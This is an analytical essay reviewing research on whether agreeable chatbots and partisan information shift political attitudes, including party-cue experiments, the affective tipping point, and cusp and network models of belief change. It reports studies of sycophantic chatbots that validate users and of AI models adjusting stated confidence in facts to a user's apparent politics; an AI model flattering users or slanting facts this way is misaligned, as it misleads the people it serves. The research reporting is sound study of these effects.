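People's taste for agreeable chatbots seems to have a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already fairly agreeable, with a more sycophantic version. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. People may prefer an agreeable chatbot to a disagreeable one without wanting as much agreement as possible.

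### Taking an ally's word

Taber and Lodge found that people accept arguments for their own side largely at face value. Research on party cues, meaning information about which party supports a policy, suggests that partisans may accept policies the same way. In the best-known experiment, from Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003), 72 liberal and conservative students read a made-up news report about a welfare programme. Some read about a generous programme that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and provided medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. Others read about one that paid $250 a month and cut families off after 18 months. The report also named the party that supported the programme and quoted politicians from both sides.

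The table shows average support on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Students | Own party supports the programme | Own party opposes the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 5.46 | 3.15 |
| Conservatives | 5.49 | 2.69 |

Neither group was detectably more favourable to the programme that suited its ideology. The students didn't think they had followed their party. When asked what had contributed to their opinion, they rated the details of the proposal at 5.71 out of 7 and what the typical Democrat or Republican believes at 3.25.

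Even so, the students may have been thinking about the programmes themselves. A party's support is a reasonable clue to whether an unfamiliar programme fits one's values, and the politicians' quotes gave reasons as well as party labels. Students also liked each programme better when the unexpected party supported it. For example, when Republicans were in favour, the generous programme scored 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. Careful readers might find a party more convincing when it argues against its usual position.

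*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, a later paper, reports two large American experiments in which people relied less on party cues when they had information about the policy. Making them think harder didn't reduce that reliance. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), the size of the effect depended on the issue. Some people may use policy details to work out which position suits their social group, in which case information wouldn't make them more independent.

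*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* surveyed the same Americans twice and found that party cues moved people less on issues they considered important, especially when the party went against its usual ideology. The parts of commitment therefore seem to work in opposite directions, because party identity gives people a reason to follow their side while a strong attitude on the issue gives them a reason not to. A loyal voter with no settled view on water regulation would be easier for an ally to lead than one who has cared about it for years. Voters also follow parties outside experiments. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa's *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* found that Finnish voters' views shifted in response to welfare reforms that their own party had started.

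It is less clear that a chatbot becomes more persuasive just by claiming to belong to someone's party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue that mattered to them and discussed it with GPT-4.1. The chatbot posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Participants' positions on the issue ended up about the same in all four groups, so a chatbot that disagreed was not detectably more persuasive when it claimed to share their party. This fits the finding that party cues have less influence on important issues, but a few exchanges may also have been too little to change such views.

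AI that argues against people's politics can also persuade them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), partisan chatbots shifted people's opinions whether or not the bias matched their politics, and recognising the bias didn't reduce its effect. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing arguments when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had written them. If people resist opposing arguments less when they come from AI, making an AI appear to share their politics adds less to its persuasiveness.

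The clearest evidence that people scrutinise friendly AI less comes from how they judge its bias. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Without a warning, people are therefore less likely to suspect an AI that agrees with them.

Partisans believe more falsehoods that suit their side, as the Republicans in the prebunking experiment did with rumours about illegal voting. But that could be because they hear the rumours more often, not because they check them less. An agreeable chatbot could make the problem worse by expressing doubt where a partisan wants it. *AI Pandering* reports that chatbots stated different levels of confidence in the same facts to different personas, including on whether the 2020 election was secure and whether vaccines cause autism. On some questions, though, ChatGPT kept to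 the consensus whoever was asking.

### Do agreeable chatbots make people more extreme?

In the first of their three experiments, Rathje and colleagues had 1,083 Americans talk with GPT-4o about gun control or, in a control group, about owning dogs and cats. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the three chatbots that discussed gun control: one instructed to validate the person's views, one instructed to question them, and one with no special instructions. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

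*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that talking to a chatbot that validated people's views made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A chatbot that questioned people's views made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than those of the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

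The two shifts look about equal, but people who already agree have less room to move. If the shifts are points on an attitude scale from 0 to 100 and a typical participant began at 80, the validating chatbot moved her about 13% of the 20 points to the end of her own side, while the questioning chatbot moved her about 3% of the 80 points to the opposite end. On those assumptions, people responded more to the chatbot that agreed with them. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the questioning chatbot was instructed to open people up to other perspectives, not to convert them.

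Selective facts seem to have mattered more than flattery. In the third experiment, when chatbots provided facts, validating ones left people with more extreme attitudes than questioning ones did. Without facts, the two kinds had similar effects. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found something similar with ranked-choice voting, which few people have strong views about. Biased information strongly affected attitudes, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both.

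Conlon and Schwardmann provide the main evidence against the idea that agreeable AI makes people more extreme. They had 1,500 people make decisions in ten of 30 tasks, including investing money, giving to strangers and judging public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet it brought opposed groups closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. In an accompanying survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the groups would move further apart.

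Arguments that mostly favor a person's side can still give her more reason to reconsider her view if she already knows most of the supporting ones. Suppose a chatbot gives her five arguments for her view and three against it. If she had already thought of four of the five supporting arguments but none of the opposing ones, she learns one new argument for her view and three against it.

The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it did not push them significantly further apart than having no chat at all. The ordinary chatbot moved people's choices away from their first leanings, yet it also made them more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. A rise in certainty after a conversation therefore doesn't prove that someone has become more extreme.

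The results may differ from those of Rathje and colleagues because few of the tasks involved party politics. A first leaning on how to split an investment is much weaker than a view on abortion, and people probably know fewer of the arguments about investing. A partisan who has mostly heard her own side could benefit from the opposing points that an ordinary chatbot includes, but a chatbot told to validate her would leave many of them out. The two studies' results are more similar for ordinary chatbots, since GPT-4o without special instructions also did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

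Single messages can also strengthen existing views. In another set of experiments that Walsh describes, people read AI-written messages in favour of policies such as a carbon tax or a public smoking ban. The effects were small overall but strongest among people who already supported the policy. In most of the conversational experiments, opponents moved further than supporters. This may be because a chatbot can answer opponents' objections, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that this is the reason.

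A rough calculation suggests that ChatGPT's memory has a much smaller effect than these validating chatbots. It assumes that one of these chatbots would have scored the full 3 points for slant on the Princeton scale, and that the effect on attitudes is proportional to slant. Memory's shift of just under 0.1 points in slant would then make attitudes less than a tenth of a point more extreme in one conversation. Experiments with one brief conversation can't show whether the effects of hundreds would add up or whether each would fade before the next.

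### Turning supporters into voters

Even if a chatbot that takes a supporter's side barely changes her opinion, it might persuade her to vote. In their American election experiment, Lin and colleagues asked people before and after the conversation how likely they were to vote, from 0% to 100%. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot raised their answers by 2.64 points on average, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot raised theirs by 2.37. Answers did not change significantly among people who talked to the other side's chatbot.

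These changes could partly reflect drift in people's answers, so the table also shows the difference between supporters who talked to their own side's chatbot and similar supporters who talked to the other side's.

| Supporters of | Change after talking to own side's chatbot | Difference between the two chatbots | Difference among people below 100% at first | Difference among people at 100% at first |
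|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | +2.64 | 2.21 | 4.02 | 0.80 |
| Harris | +2.37 | 2.13 | 5.16 | 0.53 |

Almost all the effect came from people who weren't already certain to vote. This is partly a ceiling effect, since at least half of the supporters had chosen 100% at the start. But the limit is also real, because a chatbot can't make someone who is certain to vote any more likely to do so. AI that takes their side therefore affects turnout most among half-hearted supporters, who are probably less committed than average.

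The effect was less consistent elsewhere. In Canada, Carney supporters who talked to their own candidate's chatbot ended up 0.45 points more likely to vote than those who talked to the rival's. The difference for Poilievre supporters was 1.55 points, and neither difference was significant. Canadians who began below the median likelihood of voting reported a likelihood more than 5 points higher after talking to their own candidate's chatbot, though some of that increase is probably regression to the mean. In Poland, an effect appeared among Trzaskowski's supporters but not among Nawrocki's.

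All these numbers measure voting intentions that people reported just after the conversation. If those intentions predicted turnout perfectly, a million conversations with American supporters would produce about 22,000 extra votes, and more if a campaign could pick out those who weren't certain to vote. The real number is probably much lower, because people may overstate how likely they are to vote and may lose interest before election day. Each extra vote also changes the margin by one, half as much as winning over someone who would have voted for the rival.

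A supporter who already votes can still donate, campaign or join a protest. In the British petition experiments, chatbots prompted action mainly among existing supporters. *AI Pandering* found that chatbots encouraged action more often when they talked to ideologically extreme personas, but these users were simulated, so the study can't show how many real people would have acted.

### Is this just ordinary campaigning?

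Campaigns have long tried to get their supporters to vote, and most people consider higher turnout a good thing. If a voter knows that her party runs the chatbot she is talking to, and it gives her accurate reasons to vote, it is hard to call the conversation dangerous. A canvasser at her door would do much the same, and the other party can use chatbots too.

The comparison with a canvasser is weaker if the voter believes the chatbot is neutral. She knows that a canvasser wants her vote, so she can allow for what he leaves out. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study saw no bias in chatbots instructed to validate them, so they had little reason to make that allowance. Such a chatbot could give a voter only true facts and still leave her with a mistaken picture of the candidates.

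In the Princeton audit, by contrast, ChatGPT's answers moved towards Democrats' side for Democrats and towards Republicans' side for Republicans, so the slant doesn't necessarily help either party win. It could still give two neighbours from different parties different impressions of the same Senate race. Neither could easily notice the slant without comparing answers with someone from the other party or asking again with memory turned off.

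## Is there an amount of contrary information at which loyalty gives way?

Even a voter who mostly hears her own side will sometimes learn something she dislikes about her candidate. In Kunda's account, she can explain it away only while she can find a justification that sounds reasonable, so enough bad news should eventually lower her opinion of him. Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) tried to measure how much is enough in *The Affective Tipping Point*. They concluded that a little bad news makes people like a favoured candidate more, and that it counts against him only beyond a certain amount, the affective tipping point. If partisans had such a threshold, a campaign might push them past it with a chatbot, which can make dozens of claims in a few minutes.

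### A 25-minute campaign

Redlawsk and colleagues recruited 207 adults in eastern Iowa, aged 18 to 88, and analysed data from 189 of them. They excluded eight who didn't finish or didn't take the task seriously, and ten who read far less or far more than the rest. Each participant registered as a Democrat or a Republican and followed a simulated presidential primary between four invented candidates from that party. Headlines appeared and disappeared on a screen, and participants could click on one to read a candidate's position on an issue, an endorsement or a remark about his character.

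After about seven minutes, participants chose a favourite and rated all four candidates from 0 to 100. From then on, the computer made some of the information about the favourite unwelcome, so a supporter of abortion rights might learn that her favourite opposed them. The researchers randomly set the chance of unwelcome information at 0, 10, 20, 40 or 80% for each person. Participants rated the candidates twice more during the campaign and again after voting.

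Participants saw a different share of unwelcome information than the researchers had set, because they chose what to read and because few people agree with a consistently liberal or conservative candidate about everything.

| Chance set by the researchers | People | Average share that was unwelcome | Favourite's rating by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37 | 15.5% | Slight rise |
| 10% | 37 | 24.2% | Slight rise |
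| 20% | 34 | 34.3% | No significant change |
| 40% | 43 | 39.3% | Fall |
| 80% | 38 | 74.6% | Fall |

The researchers also regrouped people by how much unwelcome information they had actually read. The 18 who read none ended up liking their favourite somewhat less than those who read a small amount, which averaged about 20% of their information. These groups weren't randomly assigned, and people who agree with a candidate about everything may differ from others in ways that also affect their ratings. For their main analysis, Redlawsk and colleagues therefore used the randomly assigned levels to predict how much unwelcome information each person would read.

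### Excuses first, anxiety later

Their explanation combines two theories. They expected a small amount of bad news about a favourite candidate to strengthen a voter's support through motivated reasoning, because she would respond by recalling what she likes about him. Redlawsk (2002) had reported such a backfire effect in a similar experiment.

Redlawsk and colleagues expected large amounts of contrary information to trigger a different process, which the political scientist George Marcus and his colleagues call affective intelligence. In this theory, people rely on habit until something clashes with their expectations. The clash makes them anxious, and anxiety makes them pay attention and learn. Redlawsk and colleagues suggested that slightly anxious people still make excuses, but that mounting anxiety eventually forces them to look at the evidence properly.

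Several results fit this account. Participants took about 7% longer to read an unwelcome item than a welcome one of the same length. Those who saw a little unwelcome information later recalled more good things about their favourite than those who saw none or a lot. As the amount of unwelcome information grew, people found the decision harder and felt less confident in it, and their negative feelings increased more during the study. But at the highest amount, the decision became easier again and negative feelings increased less. Fewer than one in five people in that group stayed with their first choice, and the researchers think they had accepted that they were wrong about him.

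These results don't show that anxiety caused the change. The researchers measured negative feelings before the campaign and after the vote, so they can't tell whether people became anxious before they lowered their ratings. Their scale covered ten feelings, including guilt, hostility and irritability, so someone who was only annoyed with her candidate would have scored as more anxious. They tried to create anxiety by telling about half the participants that the project's funding depended on their performance, but the instruction was too weak to have the intended effect.

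### Reading the curve

The tipping point itself comes from an equation that the researchers fitted to the data. If *x* is the percentage of unwelcome information, the favourite's rating changes by

1.207*x* − 0.055*x*² + 0.0005*x*³

points compared with the rating from someone who met none. The first term raises the rating and the second lowers it. The second grows faster, so it soon outweighs the first. The third term raises the rating again at high doses.

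The curve changes direction where its slope is zero:

1.207 − 0.11*x* + 0.0015*x*² = 0

This has two solutions, *x* = 13.4 and *x* = 59.9. The rating therefore rises until about 13% of the information is unwelcome, falls until about 60% is, and then rises again.

| Unwelcome information | Predicted difference in rating |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | +7.1 |
| 13.4% | +7.5 |
| 20% | +6.1 |
| 30% | +0.2 |
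| 40% | −7.7 |
| 60% | −17.6 |
| 80% | +0.6 |
| 100% | +70.7 |

There are two thresholds. Beyond 13%, each further piece of bad news lowers the voter's rating of the candidate, but the rating is still higher than if the voter had heard no bad news. That advantage disappears at about 30%. Redlawsk and colleagues put this second threshold at 28%, presumably because they used coefficients with more decimal places.

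These percentages are less precise than they look. The same 189 people read about 11 items on their favourite between the first and third polls, according to an earlier analysis, *The Tipping Point* (Emmerson, 2006), so 13% is one or two items.

The right-hand end of the curve is plainly wrong. Redlawsk and colleagues think ratings stopped falling at high levels of contrary information because people lost interest in their old favourite and began reading about his rivals. That could explain why ratings levelled off, but not the steep rise the equation predicts. Under the equation, a candidate who disagreed with the voter about everything would finish 71 points above one who agreed with her about everything. Rounding can't explain this, because any coefficients that round to the published ones still put the candidate who disagreed at least 15 points ahead.

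### Does a little bad news really help?

The early rise is the surprising part of the finding, but the evidence for it is weak. The three groups with the least unwelcome information did not differ significantly from one another, even on a lenient test. The paper describes all three terms of the equation as significant, but the first, which produces the rise, has a p-value of 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

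However, the groups were too small to rule out a real rise. Emmerson's figures imply that changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 14 points even between the first two polls. With 37 people in each of two groups, the group averages would have to differ by more than 6 points to be statistically significant, so an increase of 3 or 4 points could easily have gone undetected.

The experiment also provides little evidence about very low doses of contrary information. According to the curve, ratings rise between 0 and 13%, but even the group assigned to 0% encountered 15.5% on average, so no group's average dose fell within that range.

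Another problem is that a cubic curve like this one is always bending, so it can't stay flat, then drop, then level off. Suppose bad news has no effect until it makes up half of what people read, and then lowers ratings by 10 points. If people's shares of bad news are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the best-fitting cubic rises by 3 points to a peak at 17%, falls, and turns upward again at 83%. This cubic looks a lot like the published curve, even though no ratings in the example rose.

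A rise in a candidate's rating at low doses of bad news is also easy to misread. Someone in the 10% group could have ended up liking her candidate more because most of what she learned about him was good, and a fair-minded voter would have responded the same way. The bad news itself helped him only if his rating rose more than it would have without any bad news, and the data can't settle whether it did.

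Emmerson's analysis shows how much the threshold depends on the method. She fitted a straight line to the change in ratings between the second and third polls:

change = 2.12 − 0.0787*x*

The predicted change is zero at 26.9%, which she took as the tipping point. The same people therefore have a tipping point of 27% in one analysis and 13% in the other. The straight line doesn't show excuse-making either, because more bad news always lowers the predicted rating. The favourite gains when most of the news is good and loses when enough of it is bad. The link between dose and rating was barely significant, and only on a one-tailed test, which counts evidence in just the expected direction.

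The evidence for the fall at high doses is stronger. Ratings dropped significantly more in the 40% and 80% groups than in the other three, and the researchers assigned people to groups at random. But the 40% group saw, on average, only 5 percentage points more unwelcome information than the 20% group, whose ratings barely moved. Either there is a very sharp threshold somewhere between 30% and 40%, or chance exaggerated the gap between these two groups. The safest conclusion is that people like a new favourite less once they learn enough unwelcome things about him.

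### A favourite of seven minutes' standing

The experiment gives no threshold for partisans. Redlawsk and colleagues chose a primary, where every candidate belongs to the voter's own party, so that differences in partisanship wouldn't complicate the results. They expected strong partisans in a general election to have "a very high tipping point", but left testing the effect of party to later work.

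The loyalties that gave way were also new. Participants had known their favourites for about seven minutes when the bad news began, and abandoning one meant choosing another member of the same party. A lifelong party voter has far more to weigh against a few unwelcome facts, so it would be a mistake to apply the 13% or 28% figure to her.

A percentage is hard to apply outside the laboratory. The software supplied everything that participants knew about the candidates, so the researchers could calculate what share of it was unwelcome. When a chatbot makes twenty points against a voter's candidate, 100% of the information she gets in that conversation is unwelcome. But if she has also seen several hundred posts supporting the candidate that month, those twenty points are a small share of what she has heard. We can't tell from the experiment which of these percentages would matter.

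### How many disagreements can a party label survive?

Later researchers changed the design of the Iowa experiment, and none seems to have replicated it directly. Mummolo, Peterson and Westwood (2019), in *The Limits of Partisan Loyalty*, came closest to the question that experiment left open. In July 2016 they showed 3,074 Americans pairs of invented candidates, with randomly chosen party labels and positions on issues such as immigration and Obamacare. The analysis covers partisans who had to choose between a Democrat and a Republican.

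People chose their own party's candidate 88% of the time when the candidate agreed with them on all four issues the researchers could compare, and 45% of the time when the candidate disagreed on all four. With three disagreements, the average partisan was still more likely than not to choose their party's candidate.

A second experiment, with 1,439 people in 2018, separated issues that divide the parties sharply, such as abortion and assault rifles, from ones that don't, such as tariffs on Chinese goods. Support again fell below half when the candidate disagreed with the voter on four divisive issues, but it was 74% when the four disagreements were on other issues and the candidate agreed with the voter on the divisive ones.

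Support fell fairly steadily as disagreements accumulated, rather than suddenly at four. In the first experiment, agreeing with a candidate on one issue instead of none raised support by 9 percentage points, agreeing on three raised it by 33, and agreeing on four raised it by 45. A candidate who agreed with a voter on all four issues and then broke with her on one would therefore lose about 12 points. There is no sign here that people ignore the first disagreement or become more loyal because of it. Four is the number of disagreements at which support drops below 50%, and it was also the largest number that the analysis of the first experiment could include.

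A vote changes only when a voter's opinion of her candidate crosses a threshold, so someone whose opinion falls a little with each disappointment can seem immovable until she switches.

People in these studies saw all of a hypothetical candidate's positions at once, so the results may not show how people react as bad news accumulates. Mummolo and colleagues describe the average partisan and don't give separate thresholds for the strongest partisans. They also note that real candidates seldom break with their party on several major issues, so most voters never have to choose between party and policy in this way.

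### Real leaders who get their facts wrong

In *Does truth matter to voters?*, Aird, Ecker and colleagues (2018) showed 370 Australians statements by either Bill Shorten, who led the Labor party, or Malcolm Turnbull, the Liberal prime minister, then told them whether each one was true. For example, Shorten had claimed that nine in ten Australians spend more than 90 minutes a day commuting, when fewer than two in ten do. Everyone saw four false statements. Half the participants also saw four true statements, and the other half saw one true statement.

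With equal numbers of true and false statements, support for the politician didn't change. With four false statements and one true one, support fell, including among people who favoured his party. Average feelings towards the politician dropped from 48 to 39 out of 100. Loyalty might give way somewhere between 50% and 80% false statements, but these results don't establish that.

But the balanced set didn't lower support for the leader people opposed, either, and they had no reason to protect him. Aird and colleagues suggest that voters may expect an even mixture of truth and error from a politician. Evidence that matches expectations shouldn't change even a fair-minded person's view. The result also suggests that the amount of contrary information alone doesn't determine whether support falls. Both groups learned of four falsehoods, but support fell only in the group that learned of fewer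 true statements.

The same kind of experiment had much less effect in the United States. Swire-Thompson, Ecker and colleagues (2019), in *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar*, again found no change in feelings when true and false statements were balanced, and an extremely small fall in feelings towards the politician when false statements predominated. Aird and colleagues report a drop from 45 to 43 points, less than a quarter of the Australian drop. According to Northeastern University's *Learning that Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump lied doesn't change supporters' opinions*, the study had about 1,500 participants, used statements by Trump and Sanders, and produced the same result for Democrats and Republicans.

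American partisans may need far more bad news before they give up on a leader, as Redlawsk and colleagues expected. Australia's less polarised politics would fit that explanation. But many Americans already rated the other side's politician close to zero, so their ratings had little room to fall. Most people also had little left to learn about Trump. Neither study tested enough mixtures to locate a threshold, and neither measured anxiety. Any threshold would probably shift with the situation, since partisans in Kim's study gave the same opposing message less weight in a hostile setting.

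### What would make someone leave her party?

Losing faith in a politician is a smaller step than giving up a party identity. In *Americans Can Imagine Changing Partisan Affiliation*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2025) first tried to shift party identity with ordinary campaign messages, by video and by mail, and failed repeatedly. They concluded that such messages are far too weak and that they should study events on the scale of Watergate or the September 11 attacks.

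The researchers could not assign such events at random, so in the spring of 2024 they asked people to imagine them. In one scenario, Trump wins the election, abandons Ukraine and lets Russia invade Poland. In another, Republicans arm more teachers and police officers, and school shootings almost disappear. Participants then said which party they would identify with in that world. Among partisans who read scenarios that favoured the other party, 12% imagined switching to it, compared with 5% of those who read that little would change.

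The shifts people imagined are of a plausible size, though people may be poor judges of what they would do. Coppock and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people's predictions of how a scandal would affect their support for a state senator came close to the effect in a real experiment. They also cite studies in which identification with the Republican party fell by 2 to 10 percentage points after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

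Even so, 88% of partisans did not imagine changing sides. When the researchers asked about people's actual party identity after the scenarios, it hadn't changed. If some amount of contrary information breaks party loyalty, it seems to be well beyond anything researchers have been able to put into a survey. But each scenario described one huge event, so the results can't show how years of smaller disappointments would affect loyalty.

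## Can a belief hold steady and then change suddenly?

A voter might stay loyal through years of small disappointments until one more ends that loyalty. People call this a tipping point, but they use the term for three different claims that need different evidence.

After their mock primary, Redlawsk and colleagues made the mildest claim, that a person's response to bad news has a threshold. Past that threshold, the person may still change gradually. A stronger claim is that a person has two stable states, for and against, so a belief under growing pressure holds and then jumps from one to the other. A third claim is that once a determined minority in a group is large enough, the majority quickly follows it.

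### Groups that tip

The clearest experiment is about groups. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, random pairs of members saw a picture of a face. They earned money if both typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different one.

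In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the population, only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% were. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to hold everywhere, and they note that people who are emotionally attached to an established behaviour could resist change more than the players in their game did.

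In this game, the right name was whatever the next partner would type, so a participant who kept meeting the new name had a good reason to adopt it. Each person who switched made the new name more likely to produce a match for everyone else, and this feedback between people produced the sudden change. Nobody had to change her mind about a fact or a candidate, and a voter deciding whether her candidate is honest gains nothing by matching a stranger's answer. The experiment therefore can't show that her belief has a threshold or two stable states, though something similar might affect what party members are willing to say in public.

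Centola and colleagues also point out that governments and organisations can plant confederates in online communities. Chatbots could serve as confederates cheaply, but they would influence people through their numbers and the pressure to conform, rather than by winning an argument with any one voter.

### Two stable states in one mind

The main theory of jumps within one person is the cusp model. It comes from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about how gradual changes in a cause can have sudden effects. Van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt (2003), in *Sudden transitions in attitudes*, applied it to political attitudes, which they treated as depending on information and involvement. The model is one equation:

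dx/dt = b + ax − x³

Here x is a voter's attitude to her candidate, positive if she favours him and negative if she opposes him, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The pressure of information, b, is positive when what she knows favours him on balance. Involvement, a, is how much the matter concerns her. When a is positive, the term ax pushes her attitude further in whichever direction it already leans, and −x³ keeps it from growing without limit. Her attitude stops changing when b, ax and −x³ add up to zero.

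Suppose her involvement is 3 and the information is evenly balanced, so b is 0. Her attitude can rest at 1.73 or at −1.73. (It could also balance at 0, but the slightest push would send it to one side.) She starts at 1.73. As bad news lowers b to −2, her attitude falls only to 1. There the positive resting place disappears, and her attitude drops to −2. Removing the bad news returns b to 0 but leaves her attitude negative, because it becomes positive again only when b passes +2. This is called hysteresis, which means that removing the cause of a change isn't enough to reverse it.

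| Pressure of information (b) | Attitude while b is falling | Attitude while b is rising |
|---|---|---|
| +2.1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| +1.9 | 1.99 | −1.18 |
| +1 | 1.88 | −1.53 |
| 0 | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| −1 | 1.53 | −1.88 |
| −1.9 | 1.18 | −1.99 |
| −2.1 | −2.01 | −2.01 |

At b = 0, two equally involved voters with the same information can hold opposite attitudes, simply because they started on different sides.

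The jumps happen where 27b² = 4a³. If involvement (a) doubles from 3 to 6, the pressure (b) needed to cause a jump rises from 2 to 5.7, and the drop in attitude grows from 3 units to 4.2. The most involved voters therefore withstand the most pressure, but their attitudes also shift the most when they jump. When a is zero or negative, each value of b has only one stable attitude, so attitudes change smoothly. With a at −3, for example, a pressure of −2 moves a neutral person's attitude to −0.6, and it returns to 0 once the pressure stops.

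In *Complex Systems Research in Psychology*, van der Maas (2024) uses a business card to illustrate how a belief can hold steady and then change suddenly. If you squeeze the card from both ends, it bows to one side. It resists a sideways push for a while, then snaps across and stays there. Without the squeeze, it follows your finger and springs back when you let go. The squeeze represents involvement, and the sideways push represents information.

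If this model were right, commitment would protect a loyal voter from an ordinary campaign but leave her open to a complete reversal under enough pressure. But the model's units are arbitrary, and nobody knows how many of a chatbot's arguments would add up to a pressure of −2.

### Beliefs that hold one another up

The cusp equation describes a sudden jump, and network models offer a reason why a mind might make one. *Network Structure Explains the Impact of Attitudes on Voting Decisions* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2017) treats an attitude as a set of connected beliefs and feelings, such as believing that a candidate is honest or feeling proud of him. Each is either favourable (+1) or unfavourable (−1), and connected ones tend to have the same sign. The mathematics comes from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how atoms in a magnet tend to line up with their neighbours.

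In this model, the chance that a particular belief is favourable is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2A(t + S)))

where A is the attention a person pays to the subject, t is the pressure of information on that belief, and S is the support it gets from the others. To find S, add the strength of the connection to each favourable belief and subtract the strength of the connection to each unfavourable one.

Suppose a voter has ten beliefs about her candidate, each connected to every other with a strength of 0.1, and her attention is 2. Bad news puts a pressure of −0.5 on her belief that he is honest. If her other nine beliefs are all favourable, S is 0.9, and the chance that she considers him honest is 83%. If only five of the nine are favourable, S is 0.1, and the chance is 17%. The same news is therefore far more likely to convince her that he is dishonest when she already has doubts about him in other respects.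 Each belief that turns unfavourable also weakens the support for the rest, so her whole attitude can collapse. If her attention were only 0.1, the chances would be 52% and 48%, because her beliefs would hardly affect one another.

The cusp follows from this with a little algebra. If all connections are equally strong, the other beliefs can be replaced by their average, m, and the connections to any one belief by their total strength, J. The average settles where

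m = tanh(A(t + Jm))

in which tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps m between −1 and 1. When m is not too far from zero, this is approximately

0 = 3At + 3(AJ − 1)m − m³

This is the resting condition of the cusp equation, with b = 3At and a = 3(AJ − 1). Two stable states appear once the product of attention and total connection strength exceeds 1. In the example, this product is 1.8 at high attention and 0.09 at low attention.

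There is some evidence that beliefs support one another. Dalege and colleagues estimated 20 networks of beliefs and feelings about American presidential candidates from surveys of 16,988 people between 1980 and 2012. The more tightly connected a network was, the better people's attitudes predicted their votes (the correlation between the two measures was 0.95). But a simpler explanation also fits. If a person's ten survey answers about a candidate mainly reflect how much they like the candidate overall, those answers will agree closely with one another and with the person's vote, even if no belief affects any other.

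In *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs*, Dalege and van der Does (2022) surveyed 979 Americans four times in about a month on genetically modified food and childhood vaccines, and showed most of them a message about the scientific evidence on safety. People whose beliefs were less consistent were more likely to change them later, and their beliefs tended to become more consistent. This supports the idea that inconsistency drives change, but not that change comes in jumps. The statistical model assumed bell-shaped data with a single peak, so it couldn't represent two stable states. The researchers also didn't estimate each person's attention, which, according to an earlier version of the paper, would take a longer study.

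In *The polarization within and across individuals* (2020), van der Maas, Dalege and Waldorp used the cusp to represent each person in a simulated society, where conversations spread information and also raise attention. In what they call the persuasion paradox, a few passionate activists enter a population of inattentive conservatives, and their view spreads quickly at first. But the conversations also make the conservatives more attentive, and some of them turn firmly against the activists. The size of this backfire depends on the model's settings. Velez and Liu found little sign of backfire in their experiments with civil arguments, but their participants already cared so much about their issues that their attention may have had little room to rise.

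### A vote that flips without a jump

Behaviour can change suddenly without any of these mechanisms. Suppose a voter rates her candidate at 70 out of 100 and his rival at 55, and each argument against her candidate lowers his rating by 2 points. After seven arguments, he is at 56 and still has her vote. The eighth takes him to 54, and she switches. Someone who knew only how she planned to vote would think she had ignored seven arguments and then given way, even though all eight lowered his rating by the same amount.

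One argument in her candidate's favour, also worth 2 points, would win her back. In the cusp model, a voter who had jumped would need much more than that. Both voters might describe their change of mind as sudden, and their voting records would look the same.

### Two peaks, but few observed jumps

Most of the evidence for the cusp in attitudes comes from surveys whose answers form two peaks. If involved people have two stable states, their answers should cluster on either side of an issue, while the answers of uninvolved people should cluster in the middle. Van der Maas describes data from 1949 in which people rated their attitude to demobilisation from 0 to 6 and how strongly they felt about it from 0 to 5. The answers formed one peak among people with weak feelings and two among people with strong feelings.

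Later evidence is mixed. Van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt report that large data sets on political attitudes support the model. But they found signs that involvement may be correlated with which side people take, whereas the model treats information and involvement as separate causes. *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor?* (2025) tested the idea in five representative surveys covering 79 countries. People who were more involved did hold more extreme attitudes, and the network model's predictions held for COVID-19 vaccines. For general political orientation and attitudes to the European Union, involvement either had no effect or produced patterns that contradicted the model. Those subjects are closer to party loyalty than vaccines are, so these results are a serious problem for applying the cusp to partisans.

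Two peaks would be weak evidence, because a survey taken at one time doesn't show anyone moving between them. People may have reached opposite sides slowly over decades. Group dynamics can also split a population without hysteresis in any one person. *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies* (2025) models a society of leftists, rightists and centrists, in which people at the extremes sometimes lose their involvement and return to the centre. Polarisation in the model still increases as the society becomes more connected.

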